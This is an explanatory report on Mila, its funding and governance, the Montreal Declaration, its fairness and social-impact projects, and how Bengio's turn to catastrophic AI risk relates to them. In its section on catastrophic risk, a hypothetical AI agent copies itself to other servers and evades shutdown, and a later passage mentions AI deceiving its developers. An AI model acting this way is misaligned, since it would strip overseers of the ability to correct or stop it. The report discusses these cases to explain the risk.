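# Mila, responsible AI and Yoshua Bengio's turn to catastrophic risk

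## What is Mila, and what would count as integrating two kinds of AI research?

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, is a non-profit in Montreal that researches machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It is particularly strong in deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple computing units and underlies today's chatbots and image generators. Mila also has a long-standing reputation for responsible AI, which aims to develop and use AI in line with ethical principles such as equity, privacy, autonomy and accountability.

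In 2023 Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and he has since turned much of his work towards preventing one. Mila already had people who worked on discrimination, public policy and AI for social purposes. Whether the newer work joined theirs, developed alongside it or left the institute depends a good deal on how Mila works as an organisation.

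Mila began in 1993 as Bengio's laboratory at the Université de Montréal. By its own account, it took roughly its present shape in 2017, when the Université de Montréal and McGill University began running it jointly, in close collaboration with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal. It became a non-profit organisation in 2018. Its members also include professors from Université Laval, Université de Sherbrooke, the École de technologie supérieure and Concordia University.

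In 2017, Canada also launched the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which Mila describes as the world's first national AI strategy. The federal government funds the strategy, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) leads it. Mila is one of its three national institutes, along with the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

Bengio was born in Paris in 1964 and studied at McGill. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. According to *Leading in a New Era*, Mila's impact report for 2024–25, he is the most-cited living researcher in any discipline. In March 2025 he announced that he would step down as scientific director to spend more time on AI safety research and international policy. Laurent Charlin filled in from April, and Hugo Larochelle, a former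 student of Bengio's who had led Google's AI research lab in Montreal, took the post in September. Bengio stayed on as scientific advisor and still had that title in February 2026 (Mila, 2026).

### Size and money

Mila has grown fast, and its published totals vary, apparently because they include different groups of people. A breakdown from October 2025 lists 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers. Mila's *Canada’s National AI Strategy*, published in June 2026, gives a total of "over 1500". In September 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced a joint project with Mila and put Mila's community at close to 2,000 researchers and professionals.

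Mila's *Impact Report 2020-21* counted 87 professors, up from 64 a year earlier. If the two reports count professors the same way, more than half of the 197 arrived after that, and therefore also after the Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of ethical principles with close ties to the institute. Recruiting at this pace can change an institute's research profile even if no professor changes subject.

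Governments pay for a large part of this. *Quebec AI institute Mila opens giant new facility in Montreal* (Mann, 2019) reported C$80 million over five years from the Quebec government and C$44 million from CIFAR. In February 2026 Quebec added C$36 million. A federal registration of July 2025, which IJF reproduces in its public database, lists C$21.2 million in public funding: C$7.9 million from CIFAR, C$7.2 million from Quebec's economy ministry, C$5.9 million from the federal industry department, and small sums from the National Research Council and the city of Montreal. Mila's total income in the 2024–25 report was C$57.2 million, and its expenses were C$54.7 million. The registration may cover a different period, so these figures can't reliably show what share of Mila's income is public.

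Mila will probably receive more federal money. BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* reported in September 2026 that the minister for AI had spoken of "tens of millions" for Mila's work on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

The purposes of these grants are broad. Quebec's C$36 million is for university research, training and attracting talent, and helping businesses adopt AI. The announcement includes general praise for ethical and responsible development but sets no money aside for any one kind of research on risk. The federal contribution runs from 2021/22 to 2026/27. Its expected results, listed in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* record, include new skills for employees of Mila's partner organisations and "economic and social benefits". So the funders largely leave researchers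 to choose between work on fairness and work on catastrophic risk.

### Who decides what a Mila professor studies?

Mila's professors mostly choose their own research. They hold posts at their universities and belong to Mila as academic members. AJung Moon, for instance, is a core academic member of Mila and an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at McGill, where she leads a laboratory on the ethics of robots and other autonomous systems. She also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post under the national strategy. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* explains that the programme gives long-term funding to each holder's own research programme. Mila hosts more than 50 chair holders, who work "in line with their own expertise", according to its *Strategic Priorities*. The institute lists academic freedom first among its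 values. Students follow the same pattern, since each works under an affiliated professor.

A scientific director in this system can recruit, persuade and raise money, but he cannot order a medical imaging specialist to work on runaway AI or a fairness researcher to drop their work.

He does have some influence over Mila's direction. Mila has its own staff (71 people in the 2020–21 report), and management can direct their work in ways it cannot direct a professor's. In 2025 the institute opened three "studios" for applied projects, on AI for Humanity, AI for Climate and AI Safety. The institute's priorities can also shift with its leadership. BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research* noted a renewed focus on commercialising research since Larochelle's appointment, including a venture fund with a US$100-million target.

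Formally, Bengio's turn was a change of subject by one professor out of nearly two hundred, though he was the most famous of them and the director at the time. If other professors carried on as before, that would not show that Mila had rejected his concerns, and a few new safety researchers with a Mila affiliation would not show that it had adopted them.

### The two kinds of research

Fairness researchers study how AI systems treat groups of people unequally, and how to measure and reduce this. A typical question is whether a program that sorts job applications ranks women below equally qualified men. In a recent Mila project, Shalaleh Rismani, Leah Davis, Negar Rostamzadeh and Moon examined nearly 800 measures of AI's social and ethical effects. According to Mila's summary, most of these measures cover fairness, transparency, privacy and trust, and most assess only a model or its output.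 Few trace how the parts of a whole system interact to harm someone.

Social-impact work is a looser category. It includes projects, policy work and teaching about how AI affects people and institutions, as well as projects that use AI for a public good. For example, Mila's AI agent Allia helps families of autistic children complete applications for financial aid, many of which fail because information is missing. Families and community support workers across Quebec were testing Allia at the time of the 2024–25 report.

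Both kinds of work deal mainly with present harms, the damage that AI systems already do, such as through deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. Mila researchers built OpenFake, a dataset of political deepfakes, because older datasets contained fakes from outdated generators. They found that detectors trained on OpenFake did significantly better.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. One route is misuse. For example, a small group might use an AI system to design and release a dangerous virus. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. An AI agent with access to a company's servers might copy itself elsewhere when the staff try to shut it down, and evade every attempt to find the copies. Existential risk is narrower, covering only outcomes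 that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so a disaster that killed millions could be catastrophic without being existential.

The two fields rely on different evidence. Fairness researchers can usually identify, and often count, people whom a system has already treated badly. Researchers who study loss of control have to work largely from experiments, early warning signs and arguments about systems more capable than today's. Cooperation is still possible, but it won't follow automatically from a shared concern about harm.

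The labels "AI safety" and "responsible AI" do little to distinguish the two fields. "AI safety" means research to prevent harm from AI systems, but some authors reserve it for catastrophic risk while others include present harms. Mila uses the broader meaning. The first project of its AI Safety studio concerns a present harm, involving people in psychological distress who turn to chatbots. "Responsible AI" is equally broad. It is also one of Mila's official research priorities, under which the institute promises technical solutions to make algorithms "safer, fairer and more trustworthy". The two fields therefore already share a heading at Mila, but this does not show that researchers combine them in their daily work.

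### Three possible answers, and how to choose between them

Work on catastrophic risk is *integrated* with Mila's older research if the same people do both in joint projects. It is *alongside* if separate groups within the institute do the two kinds of research, with separate questions and papers. It is *outside* if the work has moved to another organisation. The obvious candidate is LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 after it was incubated at Mila. Such a move need not involve a quarrel, since an organisation can leave and still keep its founder's ties, its administrative help and even its location near Mila. Different parts of the work can also fall into different categories at the same time.

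Four tests help to choose between them.

The first sign of integration should be named researchers whose own work covers both present harms and catastrophic risk. Each professor supervises a group of students, so one professor with mixed interests can lead a whole laboratory to work on both. Appearing at the same event doesn't count, because it doesn't require shared research. At ALL IN 2025, a large AI conference in Montreal, Bengio spoke about safeguards while colleagues from Mila spoke about public administration and the future of work.

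Joint publications are stronger evidence, because the researchers had to agree on a question and a method. But Mila's researchers published 725 peer-reviewed articles in about a year, so even seven joint papers would make up only about 1 per cent of the output. Some papers are also hard to assign to one field. Praneet Suresh and four colleagues traced hallucinations, the false statements and invented details that AI models produce, to internal "concept units" that become active when a model receives degraded or meaningless input. A hospital worried about wrong answers today could use that finding, and perhaps so could someone who wants to monitor a much more powerful system. But a paper that is useful to both fields counts as a collaboration between them only if its authors take up both problems.

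Shared funding and management can be partly checked in Mila's accounts. The institute's financial charts for 2024–25 exclude C$2.55 million of spending on LawZero, which its report calls a "special project", and the matching revenue. That spending equals a little under 5 per cent of Mila's ordinary expenses. The same report lists nearly C$2 million in donations to support Bengio's leadership in AI safety, public policy and risk mitigation. Mila reports both sums, but each is for a particular purpose, so a common administration can coexist with separate budgets. A budget shared by fairness and safety researchers, under someone responsible for both, would count as evidence of integration.

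That leaves a common agenda, a programme of questions that neither field could answer well alone. A single test that checked chatbots for both discriminatory advice and help with weapons would qualify. A mission statement that mentions fairness and safety together would not, because such statements are easy to write. Mila's *Strategic Priorities* page has six headings, including health, robotics and responsible AI, but none for catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk may have been absorbed into responsible AI, or it may never have been an institute-wide priority. The page alone is not enough to tell which.

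Where the tests disagree, the people and their papers should count most. Professors at Mila choose their own subjects, so what they choose to work on together is the best evidence of integration. Money should count next, and official statements of purpose should count far less than either.

### Timeline

- **1993:** Bengio founds a research laboratory at the Université de Montréal.
- **2017:** The Université de Montréal and McGill join forces in Mila, and Canada launches its national AI strategy.
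- **2018:** Mila becomes a non-profit organisation, and the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI appears.
- **March 2023:** Bengio signs an open letter that calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- **January 2025:** The first full International AI Safety Report appears, with Bengio as chair.
- **March 2025:** Bengio announces that he will step down as Mila's scientific director.
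- **June 2025:** Bengio launches LawZero.
- **17 September 2026:** LawZero (2026) announces a pledge of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany.

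## What did the Montreal Declaration say, and did it cover catastrophic risk?

Mila owes part of its reputation for responsible AI to the Montreal Declaration (2018), a set of ten ethical principles for anyone who develops, uses or regulates AI. Bengio helped write it more than four years before he began to warn of catastrophe. The declaration only slightly treats discrimination and runaway AI as parts of one problem, so it gave Mila's two kinds of research little common starting point. It has a clause on withholding dangerous algorithms, but nothing on AI systems that people cannot stop.

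### From seven values to ten principles

The project began at a forum on the socially responsible development of AI in Montreal on 2 and 3 November 2017. Université de Montréal organised it with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder, and presented a preliminary declaration at the close. A committee of nine had written this draft, according to *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018), the methodology section of the official report. Bengio sat on the committee with Joëlle Pineau, another computer scientist, and specialists in philosophy, law and public health.

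The draft had seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Each came with a principle for acting on it, such as increasing well-being or respecting autonomy. Dilhac and Abrassart explain that the committee kept its statements simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and complete them.

More than 500 people then took part in some 15 deliberation workshops. The main round lasted about three months from February 2018, and further events followed until October, a few of them in Paris and Brussels. Some participants came to a "citizen café" and others to a full-day session. People could also answer an online questionnaire or make a written submission.

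Each workshop had three stages, which Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* calls exposing, debating and suggesting. The project's scientific directors first explained what AI is, which ethical questions it raises and what they expected of the participants. Groups of five to eight people, each with a facilitator, then discussed a fictional scenario set in 2025 about education, health, smart cities, justice or work. Finally, each group proposed what Quebec should do before 2025 to prevent the problems it had found.

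One health scenario concerned Soline, an elderly woman with dementia who lives at home with a robot called Vigilo. The robot prepares her pills and talks to her, and her family can view every interaction at any time. The group asked whether relatives and medical staff would still be responsible for her care, and whether Soline really wanted her family to know everything. One of its proposals was public support for open-source algorithms, to cut costs and make such systems more transparent. In an education scenario, an AI assistant detected learning disabilities in a primary school class. Participants worried that a child would have to live with "his profile" for the rest of his schooling, and they asked for training in digital literacy.

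The Montreal Declaration divides the draft's justice principle in two because workshop participants had raised two different problems under it. One principle covers diversity and inclusion, and the other covers equity, meaning that AI should reduce social and economic inequality. The workshops also led to new principles on solidarity, caution and environmental sustainability. Participants wanted to understand how an algorithm had reached a decision about them, and the Declaration addresses this under democratic participation. Knowledge is no longer a separate principle, but clauses on digital literacy and access to knowledge remain elsewhere.

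The caution principle is the one most relevant to catastrophic risk, and the public helped shape it. But Dilhac and Abrassart trace it to doubts about whether people could trust AI and whether the systems were reliable, and don't mention any fear of a large disaster. The method probably contributed to this, because a group that spent the afternoon discussing a talking pill dispenser in 2025 was unlikely to end with a proposal on AI systems that evade human control.

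The authors used the workshop results but chose the final principles themselves, aiming for coverage, balance and consistency. The public therefore influenced the Declaration a good deal but did not exactly write it.

### Whose document is it?

Mila has given two accounts of who created the Declaration. Its *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (4 December 2018) credited Université de Montréal, in collaboration with the Fonds de recherche du Québec. Mila itself supported the text and invited people to sign it. Its current web page, *Responsible AI*, describes the Declaration as "Co-created by Mila and the Université de Montréal".

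The evidence fits the older account better. The Declaration's website still calls it an initiative of Université de Montréal. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, who led the project, used almost the same words in his testimony to Canadian MPs, which openparliament.ca reproduces. He mentioned support from the provincial funder and CIFAR, and named Bengio as one member of a university working group.

Dilhac, a philosopher at Université de Montréal, headed the committee that developed the text and was one of the project's two scientific directors. The other, design professor Christophe Abrassart, ran the public deliberation. Bengio belonged to the forum's scientific committee and to the groups that wrote the first draft and the final version. He was one of eighteen authors, and the only one whose entry in the Declaration's credits mentions Mila.

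"Co-created" fits today's Mila better than the Mila of 2018. The institute now lists Bengio, Dilhac, Pineau and the legal scholar Catherine Régis among its professors with an interest in responsible AI, so four of the eighteen authors have a Mila affiliation. This suggests closer ties between the computer scientists and their colleagues in law and philosophy, but the declaration still came from a university's public consultation, not a Mila research programme. Mila's own ethics projects are better evidence of what its researchers did.

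### The ten principles

The Declaration applies to "AIS", its abbreviation for AI systems. In brief, the principles are:

1. Well-being: AI must help the well-being of all sentient beings to grow.
2. Autonomy: AI must respect people's autonomy and give them more control over their lives.
3. Privacy and intimacy: people need protection from intrusive AI and data collection.
4. Solidarity: AI must be compatible with strong bonds between people and between generations.
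5. Democratic participation: people must be able to understand, question and control AI.
6. Equity: AI must contribute to a just and equitable society.
7. Diversity and inclusion: AI must not reduce social and cultural diversity or narrow people's choices.
8. Caution: developers must anticipate harmful consequences as far as possible and act to avoid them.
9. Responsibility: AI must not make humans less responsible for decisions.
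10. Sustainable development: AI must be environmentally sustainable.

The ten headings are not listed in order of importance. They contain 62 numbered clauses, most of which concern present harms or harms that looked close in 2018. The first equity clause, for example, forbids designing or training AI in ways that "create, reinforce, or reproduce discrimination", which is a fair summary of what fairness researchers want.

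Several clauses of the Montreal Declaration remain relevant. The Declaration says users should know whether they are talking to a chatbot or a person, and it warns against AI that imitates human traits in ways that make people dependent on it. It also opposes using AI to copy someone's face or voice to damage their reputation, which is now a familiar use of deepfakes.

### What does the caution principle require?

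The eighth principle is called "Caution" in the table of contents and "Prudence" on its own page. It has five clauses. The first calls for mechanisms to limit the harmful uses of dual-use research, meaning research that can serve both good and harmful ends. The third requires strict tests of reliability and security before a system goes on the market, and public authorities must have access to these tests. The fourth covers the misuse of personal data. The fifth asks companies and public institutions in sectors where AI could seriously endanger people or society to share worldwide the errors and flaws they discover.

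The second clause comes closest to the later debate on catastrophic risk. When the misuse of a system "endangers public health or safety and has a high probability of occurrence", the Declaration calls it prudent to restrict open access to the algorithm. This was a notable position for academics to take in 2018, because the Declaration also asks that AI research "remain open and accessible to all". The tension matters to Mila now that the federal government has given it a role in open-source AI.

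But the clause has two conditions, and the second makes it poorly suited to preventing catastrophe. Suppose that misuse of one model has a 90 per cent chance of killing ten people, for an expected toll of nine deaths (0.9 × 10). Misuse of another has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million, for an expected toll of 100,000 deaths (0.01 × 10,000,000). The clause clearly supports keeping the first model out of public hands. Read literally, it gives no reason to withhold the second model, although the expected toll is about 11,000 times higher. People who worry about catastrophic risk care a great deal about unlikely but enormous disasters like this pandemic.

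The dual-use clause can reasonably be read as having no such threshold, and the principle as a whole as requiring developers to anticipate harm "as far as possible". A laboratory could therefore cite the Declaration to justify withholding the pandemic model, but it could also cite the second clause to justify releasing it. The Declaration does not explain how to weigh a small chance of a very large disaster.

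### Does loss of control appear anywhere?

The Montreal Declaration does not cover catastrophic risk. Its clauses and glossary don't mention human extinction or AI systems that resist being shut down. The Declaration often uses the word "control", but it refers to people's control over their lives and personal data, democratic control of AI, and official checks on computer code.

A few clauses are still relevant. One requires that people be able to verify "at all times" that systems are doing what their programmers intended. Another requires the creators of an AI system to be able to understand how it makes decisions that affect someone's life. A third leaves such decisions to a human being where time and circumstances permit, and a fourth reserves the decision to kill for humans in every case. An AI system that deceived its developers would violate the first clause, which safety researchers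 still lack the tools to enforce.

Still, people may be able to verify what a system is doing but unable to stop it. The Montreal Declaration treated control mainly as a question of who is allowed to decide. It assumed that once a human has the final decision, the machine will carry it out.

Dilhac and Abrassart come close to stating that assumption. They argue that AI cannot choose the aims of social life, either at present or in the short and medium term as they could foresee it. The Declaration was therefore meant to help humans choose good aims for AI. They set aside the possibility that an AI system might pursue aims of its own.

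Bengio's own writing from the time is consistent with this. In his article *The Montréal Declaration* (Bengio, 2018), published days after the launch, he named lethal autonomous weapons as his concern "from the get-go". He thought they could destabilise the world order, which is a kind of catastrophic risk. His other examples were job losses and discrimination. He described how a crime-prediction program can send more police to a neighbourhood, where they then record more crimes and so strengthen the bias in the data. In all of these cases, people or institutions use AI badly or without enough care. He made his case for precaution against AI that escapes human control later.

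In 2017 Bengio also took part in the Asilomar conference of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. According to Dilhac and Abrassart, he used it to draw attention to irresponsible and malicious uses of AI. So in 2017 and 2018 he was worried about misuse, including on a very large scale, but he had not yet made loss of control part of his public case.

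### What came of it?

The Montreal Declaration had 2,369 individual and 198 organisational signatories in November 2021, according to a presentation by Inven-T (2021), a responsible innovation group at Université de Montréal. By May 2026 the declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* listed 306 organisations, including Quebec's privacy regulator, the National Research Council of Canada, a large Montreal hospital and many small AI companies. The list also includes the Munich embassy of Užupis, a neighbourhood of Vilnius that playfully calls itself a republic. Its inclusion suggests that signing was easy.

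In December 2022 the project published an activity report on its first four years. According to the Montreal Declaration (2022) notice, the report lists efforts to publicise the principles and put them into practice, and sets priorities for the future. It draws on a consultation with the authors, their partners and the organisations that had signed. They know the Declaration well but also have reasons to view it favourably. A stronger test of the Declaration's effect would compare what companies did before and after signing, ideally alongside similar companies that never signed.

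Some of the follow-up to the Declaration was small. One project, on access to AI for people with disabilities, received C$13,276, and a Montreal theatre company developed a play about responsible AI. *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (Bretel, 2023) examines how people put the responsibility principle into practice. Mila collaborated on the study with Université de Montréal and Université Grenoble Alpes between September and December 2023, so it was still working on the Declaration months after Bengio had begun his public warnings. In June 2024 an industry event with provincial funding still included a talk on applying the Declaration, according to *Action IA* (2024).

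Dilhac and Abrassart had wanted a permanent institution to continue the work, because any fixed text would fall behind changes in AI. The Fonds de recherche du Québec did fund an observatory on the social effects of AI and digital technology, now called Obvia. It is based at Université Laval in Quebec City, and Lyse Langlois, one of the Declaration's eighteen authors, became its director. Part of Quebec's research on AI's social effects therefore had an institutional base outside Mila years before LawZero provided one for work on catastrophic risk.

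### Did the principles bind anyone?

The Montreal Declaration is not binding. Dilhac acknowledged this in his testimony on openparliament.ca, where he compared it to the Helsinki Declaration on medical research, which is not binding either. He planned to turn the principles into industrial standards, and then into human rights for a digital society. Bengio hoped they would form the basis of new laws.

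Critics saw the lack of obligation as a more serious flaw. In *How to translate artificial intelligence*, Roberge, Senneville and Morin (2020) studied how public figures explain AI to a wider audience and gain authority by doing so, with the Declaration as one of their cases. In their view, its backers set the terms of the debate on ethical AI while avoiding any substantive commitment. If that is right, the principles failed to restrain companies and also helped make voluntary ethics look adequate at a time when governments might have passed laws.

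In *Politique et financement de l’intelligence artificielle au Canada* (2021), McGill researcher Ana Brandusescu examined public funding and private interests. She found that most of C$1.1 billion in federal AI funding over 13 years had gone to the private sector and to academic projects with close links to industry, as The Logic reported in *Federal funding for Canada’s big AI push flows to small group*. Canada had no clear regulatory framework to accompany the funding. In the announcement of her report, the Centre for Interdisciplinary Research on Montreal's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Funding in Canada* (2021), she asked how private interests affect the way that "AI public policy gets written". Her argument concerns the whole Canadian system, so it bears on the Declaration only indirectly, but it explains why a local industry that relied partly on public money would welcome a respected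 ethical text that placed no burden on it.

The project's own documents give some support to this suspicion. One stated purpose of the principles is to cultivate social trust in AI systems, and Dilhac told MPs that AI could not be deployed without public trust. Pineau ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal when she helped to write the text. But some clauses go against companies' interests. The Declaration says that companies should open their code to public authorities, that society should recognise users' online activity as labour, and that there should be enough competition to prevent monopolies. Nearly all the workshop participants wanted to bring private interests into line with the public interest, and every group named legal provisions among its priorities. Although the Declaration's content was often demanding, companies could sign it safely because nobody had the power to enforce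 it.

Dilhac and Abrassart had heard most of these objections during the consultation and printed them, including the questions of whether this was a vain academic exercise and whether an ethical framework for AI amounted to an endorsement of AI. They conceded that such distrust had a historical basis, since earlier technologies and their promoters had let people down. They replied that criticism alone would neither stop innovation nor change its course, so critics should join the deliberation and help steer it. Dilhac added in Parliament that industry "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" in place of citizens and experts.

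The reply depends on the premise that AI development will continue whatever anyone says. That was a common view in 2018, and it makes a voluntary declaration look like the best option available. Bengio later acted on a different view when he signed the March 2023 call for a six-month pause, something his co-authors had treated as unattainable.

Binding rules might not have satisfied the critics either. In *Challenging Privatization in Governance by AI*, Brandusescu (2025) argues that big technology companies influence the direction of AI governance under government regulation as well as self-regulation. According to *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, for example, Canada's proposed AI and Data Act came from a federal economic development department that had to both promote and regulate AI, and the public had too little part in it. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister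 had Parliament prorogued, and the companies that had signed the Declaration were still free to ignore it.

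## What fairness and social-impact work did Mila build?

The Montreal Declaration was not enforceable, so applying its principles was voluntary. Mila applied some of them through AI for Humanity, a team that builds software for social purposes, teaches responsible AI and advises governments. Professors such as Golnoosh Farnadi and AJung Moon also run their own research programmes on fairness and ethics. Most of this work held steady or grew after 2023, while Bengio's attention moved to catastrophic risk. Mila's 2024–25 accounts don't show how much it spent on the fairness and social-impact work.

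### AI for Humanity

Mila presented itself early on as an institute with a social purpose. Its web page *AI for humanity*, from about 2019, listed work on disaster management with the Red Cross, on agriculture and on the use of French in AI. It also mentioned Mila's ambition to become "the global authority in responsible AI development".

The team of the same name consists of specialists in AI ethics and governance, who work with academics, companies, governments and civil society. On its website in 2024, Mila described the team as "growing" but did not give its size. Mila's management can expand or close the team, so whether it grows or shrinks is a better guide to the institute's priorities than any one professor's papers.

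In spring 2024 the team had five applied projects. AI against Modern Slavery develops software to help people check the statements that companies must publish about slavery in their supply chains. Few people have time to read thousands of these statements, so the software reads them and assesses whether each company has complied with the law. Another project uses satellite images to identify farms that practise regenerative agriculture, which can store carbon and reduce soil erosion. Databank was planned as a search engine for AI laws and policies around the world. The other two, Biasly and Infrared, deal more directly with harm to people.

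### Biasly and Infrared

Biasly is a project to find, correct and remove misogynistic language in text, and to teach people how writers express bias against women. Mila already listed it in about 2019, under the name BiaslyAI.

Sexism is hard for a program to detect because sexist sentences often contain no offensive words. A list of banned terms would miss "She drives well for a woman" and flag a woman who quoted the abuse she had received. A program can do better if it learns from many sentences that people have labelled as sexist or harmless. The labellers have to agree on what counts as sexist, which is partly a question about language and society. This helps explain why Mila made Biasly a multidisciplinary project and planned to publish a new dataset as well as a tool.

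Correction is a separate problem. Deleting "for a woman" repairs the sentence about driving, but "Women are too emotional to lead" has no harmless version, so a tool could only remove it or explain what is wrong with it.

Biasly aims to detect bias in people's writing, whereas much fairness research studies algorithms' decisions. The two are connected because language models learn from human writing and can repeat its prejudices.

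Infrared is software that flags online network activity showing signs of human trafficking. The team consulted lawyers, ethicists, criminologists and survivors of trafficking while developing it. Their advice matters because a missed case may leave a victim without help, while a false alarm could send the police to someone who has nothing to do with trafficking.

False alarms can outnumber real cases when the crime is rare. Suppose a tool scans 100,000 online advertisements, of which 1,000 involve trafficking. It flags 90 per cent of those, or 900, but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 99,000, or 4,950. Only 900 of its 5,850 flags, about 15 per cent, are correct. Investigators might still use it to decide where to look first, but they couldn't treat a flag as evidence of a crime.

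These numbers are invented. Mila's description of Infrared gives no error rates, so its belief that the project could lead to "more lives being helped or saved" is reasonable but not yet supported by results.

### How do researchers turn fairness into a formula?

Farnadi is an assistant professor at McGill and a core academic member of Mila. At her EQUAL Lab, specialists from several disciplines develop ways to reduce algorithmic bias in fields such as healthcare and finance. To do this, researchers have to define a general word like "fair" as a condition that a computer can check, and there is usually more than one possible definition.

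*A Unifying Framework for Fairness-Aware Influence Maximization*, which Mila lists among its responsible AI publications, is an example of this research. Influence maximisation means choosing a few people in a network so that a message they pass on reaches as many others as possible. A health agency might use it to choose who should spread news of a vaccination clinic. If the best-connected people all belong to the majority, the choice that reaches the most people overall can leave a minority almost uninformed.

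The framework treats the choice as an integer programming problem, in which the unknowns are whole numbers. For example, 1 can mean "recruit this person" and 0 can mean "don't". A user can add fairness either as a constraint that every solution must satisfy or as a change to the goal.

Take two groups, A and B, with *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> members, and suppose that the message reaches *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> of them. One possible definition of fairness is that the message should reach nearly the same share of each group:

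|*r*<sub>A</sub>/*n*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>/*n*<sub>B</sub>| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest gap the agency will accept. For example, suppose the agency can recruit only two people in a town with 80 people in group A and 20 in group B. If it picks the two best-connected people, the news reaches 62 people: 60 members of A (75 per cent) and 2 of B (10 per cent), a gap of 0.65. If it picks one person from each group, the news reaches 54 people: 44 members of A (55 per cent) and 10 of B (50 per cent), a gap of 0.05. An agency that sets ε at 0.1 must choose the second pair and accept that eight fewer people will hear about the clinic.

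Instead of setting a limit, the agency could subtract a penalty from the total, equal to the gap multiplied by some weight. With a weight of 10, the first pair still scores higher, 55.5 to 53.5. With a weight of 20, the second pair scores higher, 53 to 49. The two pairs tie at a weight of about 13.3. The calculation doesn't determine the right weight, but it shows how many people the agency would give up for a more equal result.

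Earlier researchers had designed a separate algorithm for each version of the problem. With the new framework, a user can switch to another definition of fairness and let standard software find the solution. In experiments, the framework was competitive with the existing algorithms. A constraint like the one above can be difficult to apply in practice because the agency must know who belongs to which group, and people may have good reasons to keep that private.

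### Moon's work on robots

Moon's RAISE Lab at McGill borrows from safety engineering to turn ethical principles into tools that help designers identify and reduce possible harms. Aircraft and car makers have established ways to evaluate a whole product before anyone uses it, but according to McGill University, AI and robotics still lack widely adopted methods for doing so.

A system can fail even when each of its parts passes its own test. For example, a robot that delivers medicine in a hospital may have a camera that recognises people reliably in tests and brakes that meet their specification, yet it could still hit a patient in a wheelchair because the camera sits too high to see her in time. If the robot endangers mainly wheelchair users, the failure is also one of fairness, but comparing the camera's accuracy across skin tones would not reveal it.

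Moon and her colleagues found this gap in their study of nearly 800 ethics measures. They sorted the measures under 11 ethical principles and linked each to parts of an AI system and to possible risks and harms. According to Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025*, they suggested that measures tied to the risks of a whole system could help regulators as well as companies.

"Safety" has its ordinary engineering meaning in this work, as it does for a lift or a car. The method might extend to more powerful systems, but it is usually applied to machines that people could soon meet in a corridor. Moon has also advised the federal government on AI and leads a project on how AI regulation affects Canadian robotics.

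### Advice for governments

Mila's policy work began before Bengio's public warnings. Mila and UN-Habitat, the United Nations programme for sustainable cities, produced *AI & Cities*, a white paper to help governments use AI responsibly in urban areas. ActuIA, a French trade publication, covered it in October 2022. Mila also published a book with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. *Missing links in AI governance* argues that AI urgently needs better governance.

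Some of the later work dealt more directly with legislation. In spring 2023 the federal industry department commissioned Mila to hold a workshop on psychological harm from AI, because officials needed to know what the term could mean in the bill containing the proposed AI and Data Act. Shalaleh Rismani, who also worked on the study of ethics measures, led the review of existing research.

In November 2024 Mila and CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, released a report on gender equality that drew on consultations with more than 200 people from over 50 countries. Its recommendations included legal recourse for people who suffer discrimination by AI. So Mila was still producing substantial policy work on discrimination well over a year after Bengio began to talk about catastrophic risk.

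The AI Policy Fellowship followed in August 2025. Its first 13 fellows came from universities, industry, government and civil society, and each spent six months on a project with Mila researchers. One fellow, Hayes, studied chatbots and young people and found two gaps in Canadian law, described in *Designing Safer AI Chatbots*. The main privacy statute for companies does not cover inferred data, such as a psychological profile a chatbot company builds from a teenager's conversations. The failed Online Harms Act would not have helped much, because it covered services that host users' posts but not text generated by chatbots.

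Hayes proposed bringing chatbots under a revived version of that act. Developers would have to assess the risks to children before release, and the law would ban designs that make minors emotionally dependent. An independent regulator could audit companies.

The brief drew partly on Gen(Z)AI, an assembly that was due to bring together 100 Canadians aged 17 to 23. The assembly planned to cover four subjects in four cities, with chatbots assigned to Toronto, so if the groups were equal, only about 25 young people discussed chatbots in depth. Their views are useful for deciding which problems deserve attention, but they can't show that a measure such as limiting the length of conversations would protect anyone.

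### Courses and Indigenous programmes

Most AI researchers learn little about ethics or law during their formal education. Mila created TRAIL (Trustworthy and Responsible AI Learning) to address this, and Moon played a key part in shaping it. The programme had two versions, one for researchers, with some sessions designed for particular Mila laboratories, and one for people in industry. After Mila revised the programme, 162 professionals took it in 2025. Another 244 people, including judges and public servants, attended courses made for their fields.

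Mila runs the Summer School in Responsible AI and Human Rights with Université de Montréal. The school lasts about a week and brings together people from different countries and disciplines. IVADO (2025), a Montreal research consortium, announced that the school's first edition abroad would take place in Mexico City in May 2026, in partnership with a Mexican public research centre.

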